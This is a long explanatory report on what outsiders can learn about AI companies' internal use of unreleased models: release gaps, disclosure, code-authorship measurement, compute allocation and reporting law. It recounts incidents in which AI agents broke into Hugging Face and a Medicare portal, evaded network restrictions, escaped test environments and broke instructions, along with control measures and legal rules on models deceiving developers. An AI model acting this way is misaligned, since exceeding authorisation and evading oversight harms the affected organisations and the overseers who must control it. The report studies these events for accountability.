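OpenAI said that its experimental 2025 mathematics model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and that it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. GPT-5 went on sale 19 days later, but OpenAI had already said that it was a different model. The gap between the experimental model and a public release of similar ability was presumably a matter of months, but this estimate relies on OpenAI's forecast.

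Mythos Preview has the best-documented start date in the table. Anthropic's staff were using it by 24 February 2026, at least six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. The public heard of it early because a default setting in Anthropic's content management system, which holds material for its website, made uploaded files public. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that the setting exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents. They included two drafts of the same announcement, one calling the model Mythos and the other Capybara, although the second still had the old name in its subtitle. Anthropic confirmed to Fortune that it was developing the model and called it "a step change".

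The leak made the news public only about 11 days early, after at least a month of internal use. The drafts were good evidence that the model existed and that Anthropic planned a slow release. They were weaker evidence of the model's ability, because outsiders can't check a promotional phrase like "dramatically higher scores" until someone publishes the scores.

Mythos Preview also shows that the length of a release gap depends on what counts as a release. Anthropic was already testing the model with selected customers in March, so some outsiders had it before the 42 days ended. In April, Anthropic made it available only to selected organisations. If only general sale counts as a release, the gap continued after the announcement.

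The start dates of OpenAI's Astra models are less well documented than their release dates. On 7 August OpenAI said it was slowing work on Astra because of the model's cyberattack abilities. It had told the US government beforehand, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The model must have existed for some time by then, because the company already had preliminary test results. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it said this was its first model for which other models had played a significant role in supervising the training.

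OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to customers. It announced the decision on Monday 28 September, as reported in Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In a more specific remark quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted the model to be better at staying within its authorisation and at telling users what work it had done. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale 50 days after the announcement. Outsiders don't know how much of GPT-6.1 went into GPT-6.2, so they can't use the later model's release date to measure how long the earlier one was available only inside the company. The decision not to release GPT-6.1 also doesn't mean that staff stopped using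 it.

All of these minimums are shorter than the six months that OpenAI had GPT-4 before releasing it, but this doesn't show that release gaps have shrunk. If the minimum is 27 days, the real gap could be 27 days or half a year.

The dates also don't show how much better the unreleased models were. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that could eventually help with this. They track its models' scores over time on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, notes that the scores depend on the company's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. Perplexity also misses improvements from having a model reason step by step, which may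 account for much of the difference between an internal system and a product.

### What the incidents of 2026 revealed

OpenAI had to explain the Hugging Face breach because the damage was on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's agents began the attack on 11 July, and OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it days later. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI attributed the attack to versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual guardrails and to "an even more capable pre-release model". OpenAI thereby disclosed that it was running a model stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol that customers could not use.

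OpenAI later said that Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, so it had at least two unreleased models that summer, Astra and the one that carried out the attack. The long-horizon model, built to work on a task for long periods, may have been the attacker or a third unreleased model. OpenAI's public descriptions are too vague to tell which.

OpenAI revealed the long-horizon model in May, when it celebrated the model's work in mathematics, but it disclosed almost nothing then about how the model behaved in internal use. It later reported that the model had broken its instructions during that use, in one case by publishing test results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026) dates this report to 20 July. Transformer calculated that the report came at least ten weeks after the GitHub incident.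 If so, OpenAI already knew about the problem when it made the May announcement, or was about to find out.

The July disclosure also gave some indication of how much OpenAI's staff relied on the model. Micah Carroll, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company had withdrawn it from internal use, improved the safeguards and then given it back to staff. Roon, the pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, wrote that the company had taken down "a well loved system" and that this had hurt "internal acceleration". Both were defending their employer's conduct, but neither was trying to sell a coding tool, and a remark that people missed a model is a more natural sign of reliance than an adoption percentage. The remark doesn't show how many people missed it or how much their work slowed.

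In June 2026 an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, at least nine weeks later. Hugging Face had a shorter wait, and had found signs of its break-in itself. When the affected organisation notices nothing, the date of disclosure depends on when the developer finds out and how soon it decides to tell anyone.

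California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging many more incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information" among the systems OpenAI's agents had reached, which may refer to the Australian case. According to the state, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

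No court has tested these allegations. The figure of 80 is also hard to interpret because outsiders don't know how many tests OpenAI ran or how many of the incidents involved unreleased models. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major laboratory had found. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and would keep sharing information with the attorney general. If the case goes forward, the state may obtain internal records on unreleased models that no reporter has seen.

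The state also claims in its complaint that the models OpenAI is developing are "drastically more advanced than the models currently on the market". It may have drawn this claim from press reports and OpenAI's own statements rather than its own investigation. The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", a legal formula for things a party believes without direct knowledge, and it complains in the same document that OpenAI has told it very little.

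Soon after OpenAI's disclosures, other companies made their own. By 10 August Anthropic and Meta had separately reported that their models had escaped from test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic published a further report on incidents in October. Companies may find it easier to admit such incidents once a rival has done so, in which case the sudden run of reports in the summer would reflect a change in candour as well as in the models.

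### OpenAI's statement of 18 November

OpenAI's policy document *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, provides the most useful information about how staff use unreleased models. It treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and public release. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI's employees can give a model at that stage access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. This access raises the risk, and the company relies more on live monitoring and on the model's own good behaviour.

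In 2025, Stix and colleagues found no public evidence about the permissions that internal systems have. OpenAI has since provided some, in a statement that describes in general terms what employees can let a model access. The statement does not cover how often they grant that access or to which models.

OpenAI also described a model that got round the company's network restrictions on 20 September while still in training. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. It has since disconnected the training environments for its most advanced models from the live internet and built a "control room" that can halt research models' output within 35 seconds. Outsiders can't easily check any of this, but a reviewer with access could test the 35-second figure.

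In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. It kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused until they met stricter security rules. When it released Astra in September, OpenAI said that it now requires an alignment evaluation before internal use and does not give staff a model that fails. A company with this requirement will have a record of the day each model passed. Publishing that date would turn most of the lower bounds in the table into exact figures, with little obvious risk to security once the model is on sale.

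### The Axios investigation

Six days after OpenAI's statement, Axios published an investigation by Mills that drew on two dozen or more sources about far more powerful unreleased models. The sources said that recent advances in reasoning had shocked the researchers themselves, and that these models had become difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control in internal tests. Some sources thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

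The proposal to reserve future models for internal use lay between those positions, and it matters most for the release gap. If a company adopted it, the gap would never end, and customers' products would fall further and further behind the models its own staff used. Mills also mentions a compromise in which outsiders would benefit from the strongest models through products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics. Staff and researchers were debating these ideas. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that neither company has announced such a policy, and that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra only a week before.

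OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company's responsibility "covers how we use models ourselves, not only what we release", and that it might hold back even if that hurt the company. The spokesperson also mentioned delays to pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security. InfoCom reports that Anthropic had put that delay at six weeks and said it was not connected to any security incident. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed that it had much stronger models internally.

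That doesn't quite confirm the claim, because denying it could lead to questions about what the company does have, and a company that has just sold shares to the public, as Anthropic had, benefits from a reputation for astonishing technology. But both companies could easily have said so if the claim was badly wrong.

### How far to trust this evidence

Two dozen sources is a large number for an investigation of this kind and makes outright invention very unlikely, but it is less clear how many of them had direct knowledge. Mills describes them as familiar with the internal debates, and some work outside the two companies. A person can know a lot about a debate over a model without having used the model. If ten sources all heard about a test result at the same meeting, their accounts are not independent evidence of that result.

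Two dozen people also cannot show what most employees think, and signed statements are a better guide. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for regulating the pace of AI development, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist were among them. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and the letter is not evidence about any particular unreleased model.

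Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that "Jacob is correct here", as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports. Both spoke under their own names, so readers can judge their expertise and motives, but they mostly offered opinions about the danger. The factual claims about what is inside the companies come largely from people whom readers cannot identify, probably because making those claims could get someone fired.

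Outsiders can check some of the anonymous account against other evidence. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used an unreleased research version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Exame reports that the communities behind Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, and its library Mathlib said they had verified the proof. A checked proof is excellent evidence of a mathematical result, but it can't show how much of the work Alpöge did himself, how many attempts failed, or whether the same model is better than the public one at other tasks, such as fixing a training run.

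Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI calling GPT-6.2 Astra "our first externally released model" to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement in the company's safety framework. OpenAI may have chosen the words "externally released" to leave room for an internal model that reached the threshold earlier, or they may be a lawyer's routine caution.

"Far more powerful" is the hardest part of the account to interpret, because nobody quantified it and the comparison depends on timing. Mills may have done many of the interviews before 17 November, when GPT-6 Astra was still OpenAI's best product. If a source was comparing an internal model with GPT-6 Astra, the release of GPT-6.2 Astra may have narrowed the gap a week before the article appeared.

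The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Outsiders are more likely to hear about a model that solves a famous problem or breaks into another company than one that spends four months tidying code. Models with long gaps are more likely to become known because there is more time for them to be exposed. Suppose companies keep 100 models internal for one month each and another 100 for six months each, and each model has a 5% chance of exposure every month it remains internal. About 5 of the first group and 26 of the second would become known. The average gap would be 3.5 months for all 200 models but about 5.2 months for the known ones. The table may therefore overrepresent models with long gaps, even though each figure understates the gap for its own model.

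Every model in the table belongs to OpenAI or Anthropic, but that doesn't show that Google, Meta and xAI have nothing comparable. They may have fewer unreleased models, better security, or staff who are less inclined to talk to the press, and the lack of reports is equally consistent with all three. It also doesn't show that a company's internal models are safe, because the long-horizon model caused no public alarm for at least ten weeks after it misbehaved.

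### What protects employees who speak

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who could report on unreleased models. It covers those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act limits catastrophic risks to those such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

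The company may not punish an employee for such a report, or make or enforce a contract that forbids one. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who made a report monthly updates on what they are doing about it.

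These protections leave out most of what this section has described. A contractor or an engineer on a product team may fall outside the definition even if they see an unreleased model every day. An employee who thinks the company has kept a much better model for itself has no catastrophe to report, since keeping one is legal. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not qualify unless the employee could argue that it revealed a much larger danger. The most important limit is that the act protects people who report to officials and managers, but not those who give the same information to journalists.

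Other laws fill some of the gaps. California already protects employees generally when they report suspected violations of law to a government agency. Staff who believe their company has lied to investors about its use of AI can go to the SEC, whose rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop them. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its employees gained further protection against retaliation for reporting securities fraud. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027.

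The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further than SB 53. It would cover employees and contractors throughout the industry and protect reports to Congress as well as to regulators. It would also protect reports of a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Employees could not sign these rights away. After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. A law of this kind would make it safer for employees to speak to Congress, but it would not protect them for giving an interview to Axios.

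Confidentiality agreements limit what employees can tell the public. Until 2024 OpenAI also asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped these terms after the press found out. Employees still have ordinary duties of secrecy, and a company can reasonably argue that the existence, abilities and training methods of an unreleased model are trade secrets. Federal law lets an employee disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law, but it has no such exception for telling a reporter.

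The agreements also bind outside reviewers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research, one of the organisations now examining OpenAI from inside, cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee who wants the public to know about an unreleased model has few options besides speaking anonymously or resigning. Anonymity alone is therefore no reason to doubt Mills's sources, though readers have to rely on her judgement of who they were and what they had seen.

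## What can be inferred from public code, computing power and hiring

Programmers publish a great deal of code, which anyone can search for signs of AI. Analysts estimate how many chips each company uses and how much of that capacity goes to research. Headcounts and release dates are often public. Companies have less control over this evidence than over an executive's remarks, but little of it describes internal use directly, so any conclusion about it requires further assumptions.

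### A classifier for AI-written code

Daniotti et al. (2026), published in *Science* in January 2026, measured AI's share of public code without asking programmers or their employers. They collected more than 30 million commits, or saved sets of changes to a project, that 160,097 developers made on GitHub from 2019 through 2024. About 100,000 of the developers were in the United States, and the rest were in China, France, Germany, India and Russia. The study covered only functions written in the programming language Python. A function is a block of code that does one job. Daniotti et al. estimated that by the end of 2024 AI was writing 29% of the functions that US developers contributed, compared with 23% to 24% in Germany and France and 20% in India.

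To train their classifier, the researchers needed functions whose authorship was certain. Most of the human examples dated from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. To make the AI examples, the researchers had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. The two functions in each pair did roughly the same job, so the classifier had to learn differences in style. On functions it had not seen before, it scored an AUC of 0.96, which means that when given one AI function and one human function chosen at random, it rates the AI one as more likely to be AI-written 96% of the time.

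The researchers also compared each US developer's output at different levels of AI use. Going from no AI to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits per quarter. Experienced developers accounted for all of the gain, with 6.2% more commits, while early-career developers showed no significant change even though they used AI more. Errors in measuring each person's AI use probably make these figures too low, but developers may also use AI more in quarters when they have a lot to write anyway, which would make the figures too high. An earlier draft, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), estimated a gain of only 2.4% for almost the same AI share (30.1%).

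### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

A classifier misses some AI-written functions and wrongly flags some human ones, so the share it flags is not the true share. Its sensitivity is the proportion of AI-written functions that it flags, and its specificity is the proportion of human-written functions that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged functions are a mixture of the two kinds:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

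Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Daniotti and colleagues apply the same correction, in different notation, to all their estimates.

Suppose a classifier flags 32% of functions as AI-written, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The true share is also about 32% (0.27/0.85), because the errors nearly cancel. Out of 1,000 functions, AI wrote about 318. The classifier missed about 32 of those and wrongly flagged about 34 written by humans.

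If the specificity is 0.80, the same observation gives 0.12/0.70, or about 17%. In that case, AI wrote 171 of the 1,000 functions, and people wrote more than half of the 320 that the classifier flagged. The code is the same, but the estimate falls by almost half because the classifier is worse at recognising human work.

Researchers can test specificity on old code, where anything flagged as AI-written must be a mistake. The estimated AI-written share for 2020 was about zero. Testing specificity on recent code is harder because nobody knows for certain who wrote it. Programmers who work with AI every day may also have started to write more like it, which would lower the specificity over time.

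The classifier's sensitivity can also change. According to the draft, the AI examples came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, all old models now. Daniotti et al. found that the classifier still worked on code from newer models, though somewhat less accurately, and that retraining it on such code helped. If its sensitivity fell to 0.60 on code from 2026, an observed share of 32% would correspond to a true share of 49%. The 29% is therefore a reasonable estimate for the end of 2024, but a current figure would require testing the classifier again.

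### Tags that coding agents leave behind

Many coding agents tag each commit with a line that names the tool as a co-author. Counting these tags is much easier than training a classifier, and several websites do it. AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) reports that Claude Code's share of all public commits on GitHub rose from 0.7% in late September 2025 to 4.5% in mid-March 2026. LangPop's *The AI coding tool index* (2026) estimates that the weekly number grew from about 130,000 to about 4.1 million in the year to summer 2026.

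All AI tools together accounted for roughly 5% of public commits in March 2026, according to AI Focus. The classifier found 29% for the end of 2024, and AI use surely didn't fall in between. The figures differ partly because the first is a share of commits worldwide in every language, while the second is a share of Python functions in one country. But counting tags also misses a lot of AI-written code. Autocompletion and code copied from a chatbot usually leave no tag, and users can switch tags off.

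*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much tags miss. Its evidence of agents in public projects included configuration files, which developers add to give an agent its instructions. Vaughan (2026) notes in *Agentic Very Much* that 41.2% of the projects with such files had no trace of an agent in their commits, so a search of commits alone would have missed them. It would also miss projects that used agents but left neither kind of evidence, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

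Voluntary declarations are even rarer. *On Developers' Self-Declaration of AI-Generated Code* (2025) is based on 613 pieces of code that their developers had labelled as AI-generated. None of the labels named Code Llama, one of the four tools in the study, but some people must have used it without saying so.

Tags can overstate AI's part as well. A tag covers the whole commit, even if the agent changed one line and a person wrote the other fifty. Some tools also save a commit every time the user types a request, so ten requests for one small feature can produce ten tagged commits. Amplifying (2026), which tracks tagged work on GitHub, counts Replit's agent in such automatic commits but OpenAI's Codex in pull requests (proposals to merge a set of changes), so ranking the tools by these totals would mean very little.

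Amplifying also checked the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on GitHub and found signs of an agent in 17.8% of them. The random error for a sample that size is less than two percentage points either way. A larger concern is that these requests may all come from a short period, in which a few busy automated accounts could skew the result.

Studies that use tags to select code have the same problems. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a study of the quality of AI-written code, analysed 302,600 tagged commits from 6,299 public projects. The sample is large, but it only includes commits from people who left the tag on, and they may work differently from people who removed it.

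### From public projects to a company's private code

The *Science* study covers open-source projects, which anyone can read. To estimate what AI coding is worth to the US economy, Daniotti et al. had to assume that programmers use AI about as much in companies' private code. They note that their 29% is very close to the shares Microsoft and Amazon have claimed, and say this makes them more confident that the result applies elsewhere. Because the companies' claims are part of the argument for applying the study to private code, outsiders can't use it to confirm those claims independently. Microsoft's claim was also only a rough estimate.

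A comparison with Anthropic suggests that the assumption can be badly wrong for a single company. Before February 2025, Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code was in the low single digits, while the classifier put AI's share of public US Python functions at 29%. That gap is very wide, even allowing for different definitions and incomplete attribution at Anthropic. By May 2026, Claude's share was above 80%. An estimate of Anthropic's share based on public code would have been much too high at first and probably much too low later.

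AI use can differ between public projects and companies for good reasons. Public projects include students' exercises and weekend experiments, where it matters little whether AI writes the code. A company may forbid outside tools for security reasons, or may give its staff better tools and pay for unlimited use. Large private codebases also have conventions that an AI tool can't follow unless someone gives it access to the code.

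AI companies publish some of their own projects, and outsiders can count the tags in those. However, these projects are often libraries and examples for customers, which may have little in common with the code that trains a model. Companies sometimes develop a project in private and copy it to GitHub in large batches, which can erase the record of who wrote what. The version of Claude Code used by Anthropic's staff could also hide its part in public contributions.

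### How companies divide their computing power

AI companies need chips both to develop models and to run them for customers. Epoch AI has estimated how OpenAI divides its spending between the two. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives newer figures for Anthropic, taken from the company's prospectus.

| Company and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Research and training as a share of the total | Source |
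|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | $1.8 billion | About 74% | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $9 billion (projected) | Roughly the same | About half | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least $1.20 billion | $1.02 billion | At least 51% | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.93 billion | $2.38 billion | At least 66% | Tom's Hardware |

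OpenAI's 2024 figures come from documents it showed to investors that September, so they include forecasts for the last months of the year. The documents list $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was one year's portion of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure. If the cost was spread over three years, the total for research and training would be $6 billion and the share 77%. If it wasn't spread at all, the share would be 69%. The share therefore doesn't depend much on the assumption. The estimate leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

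Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that research used roughly half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025. That was a smaller share than in 2024, but research capacity roughly tripled because the company had far more chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2024 to about 1.74 million a year later. Multiplying each total by that year's research share gives the equivalent of about 285,000 H100s for research in 2024 and 870,000 in 2025.

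Anthropic's research share rose over a similar period. The company says customers wanted more computing power than it had, so it gave up sales by keeping about two-thirds for other purposes. This is fairly good evidence that it values its research and internal use highly. Its spending on computing and infrastructure has since grown again. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* puts it at $9.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half of the year.

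### Why research computing doesn't show who does the research

Anthropic's figure of at least $5.93 billion combines training, research and its staff's use of Claude, so readers can't tell how much of it comes from staff use.

A breakdown of computing spending by type of research would be of limited help in showing whether people or AI agents did the work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and training budget in 2024. They also found low shares at two Chinese companies, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest paid for things like experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. An experiment uses the same computing power and costs the same to run whether a person or an AI agent designed it.

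Running the agents may also take only a small share of a company's computing power. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, describes a leading company that has automated its research. The company uses 5% to 10% of its computing power to run the AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. Real agents may need more, but if the forecast is roughly right, a company could go from no automation to almost complete automation by reassigning a tenth or less of its chips.

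OpenAI reported a hundredfold rise in the share of its computing power that it used for coding, but this rise would have been very hard to detect from outside, especially if the share started near zero. Outside estimates of the company's total capacity are too rough to show it. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the end of 2025 runs from about 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter either side of the central estimate.

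Outsiders could also overestimate how much research a company's AI does if they learned that the company was using a third of its chips to run finished models for itself. Companies also run models to produce training data, and in reinforcement learning a model generates huge numbers of attempts at a task so that it can learn from the successful ones.

### Hiring, release pace and product quality

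If AI did most of a company's engineering and research, the company might hire fewer people for the same amount of work, release better models more often and have fewer faults in its products. People on both sides of the argument cite these signs, but other explanations usually fit them just as well.

Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in the year to 30 September 2026, to around 5,300, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Revenue grew by about 1,200%, so revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million. It is reasonable to ask why a company whose AI writes more than 90% of its code contributions needs almost three times as many people, though the faster growth in revenue could be an answer.

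Neither argument settles much. The 5,300 employees include salespeople, lawyers and others who write little or no code. Automation can also increase a company's need for people, as Chan and colleagues point out. Revenue per employee depends heavily on what customers buy. A company with a popular model can bring in ten times as much money without ten times as many staff, even if its employees never use AI.

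Outsiders can easily collect release dates but can't easily tell from them why models improved quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its new Opus 5.5 cost customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 cost about 25% less than Fable 5 on typical work. AI-driven research could produce quick improvements like these, but so could a larger staff or more chips, and Anthropic had both. The company also attributed the savings partly to lower prices, which are a business decision.

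Competition also affects when companies release models. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5 because scaling up its newer training methods would have taken longer, and it was under competitive pressure to release something. Safety concerns can hold a release back, as when OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. A company's releases may therefore speed up or slow down while its research continues at the same pace.

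Product quality can even mislead outsiders about the effect of AI. Suppose a team used to make 100 changes a month and 2% of them caused a fault, so customers saw two new faults. With AI, the team makes 800 changes a month and only 1% cause a fault, so customers see eight. Each change is half as likely to cause a fault, but customers see four times as many faults and may conclude that AI has made the software worse. Slow responses and outages are no better a guide, because a company that is short of chips will have them however good its code is.

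No one appears to have tested these inferences at AI companies. The nearest evidence is the Harvard study of code and releases at other firms. A proper test would need dated figures for internal AI use, research staff and computing power at several companies. Even then, researchers could compare only about five leading companies, and all three quantities have been rising at once, so it would be hard to tell which one caused a change in output.

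### Verifying what the chips are doing

Analysts can use a data centre's power supply and satellite images to estimate how many chips it holds, as Epoch AI did for the cluster it thinks trained GPT-4.5. These estimates don't show what the chips are computing. Several researchers have proposed ways to check that, mostly so that governments could enforce limits on very large training runs.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) contains one of the most detailed proposals for checking which models companies train on their chips. The chips' built-in software would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, which an inspector could retrieve later. The company would keep records of each training run and use them to prove that the run it had declared produced the model in the snapshot. Governments would track sales of AI chips so that nobody could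 build up a large stock outside the system. Shavit designed the scheme to let a company prove its claims without handing over its model or data.

A simpler approach would be to measure power use and network traffic. Chips in a large training run exchange data constantly and draw fairly steady power, whereas demand from customers rises and falls during the day. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so the cloud companies that own them could supply the readings. Those companies are not neutral, though, because Microsoft and Amazon have invested in Anthropic and Google sells competing models. Google's AI laboratory uses its parent company's chips, so no outside cloud company could check it.

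Such methods could confirm that a company had trained a large unannounced model, or that it used as much computing power for research as it claimed. They would reveal much less about automation, because an agent that writes research code and a chatbot that answers a customer put much the same load on a chip. A cloud company might be able to separate internal accounts from customers' accounts, but it would still not know whether the internal work was research, producing training data or office correspondence. To find out, an inspector would have to read what staff asked the model and what it produced, which is some of the most sensitive material an AI company has.

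Small workloads are also harder to detect. Shavit's scheme relies on very large training runs being hard to hide, because they need thousands of chips for weeks. An agent that finds a better training method might need only a few chips for an afternoon. Even a complete log of its work would show which experiments it ran, but often not whether a researcher had told it what to look for or whether anyone used the results.

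## What the law requires companies to report about internal use

Outsiders can learn little about internal use from chips and headcounts, but governments can require companies to report on it. California has done so since January 2026, New York will from 1 January 2027, and the European Union has rules that probably cover some internal use. These laws mainly concern catastrophes. They require a company to explain how it assesses and controls the dangers of its models, but not to report what share of its code AI writes or how much faster its research has become. Securities law comes closer to regulating those figures, and Anthropic has been subject to its strictest rules since selling shares to the public in November 2026.

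### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers developers of "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A model can meet the definition even if the company never releases it. However, a company has to publish a report on a new model only when it "deploys" the model, which the act defines as making it available to a third party. Separate provisions cover internal use.

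A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the research institute IAPS, points out that the act sets no minimum standard for these frameworks. A company can therefore comply by publishing a framework with few commitments and following it.

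The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. People usually call these summaries quarterly, but the act allows "another reasonable schedule" if the company tells the office in writing.

Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must say in the report whether the incident involved internal use. Most incidents on the act's list involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A company could have to report such deception by an agent even if nobody was hurt.

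The act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's models or how the company manages that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. An inflated figure for how much of a company's code is written by AI would usually fall outside the ban. A false claim that a human reviews every change an agent makes to training code might be covered if the company presented that review as a safeguard against catastrophe.

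A company can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion for Anthropic. At that rate the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, so a public lawsuit would probably worry it more than the fine.

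### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act has almost the same text as SB 53, including the requirements for a framework and an internal-use summary, but Kwon and Casper identify several differences. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and large developers must register with an office in its Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it has no equivalent of California's protections for employees who report dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

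Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028. An auditor could compare what a company reports with its internal records, a check the California and New York laws lack. How much the audits reveal about internal use will depend on what auditors examine. Checking that a company followed its own framework takes much less work than establishing how capable its unreleased models are.

### The European Union

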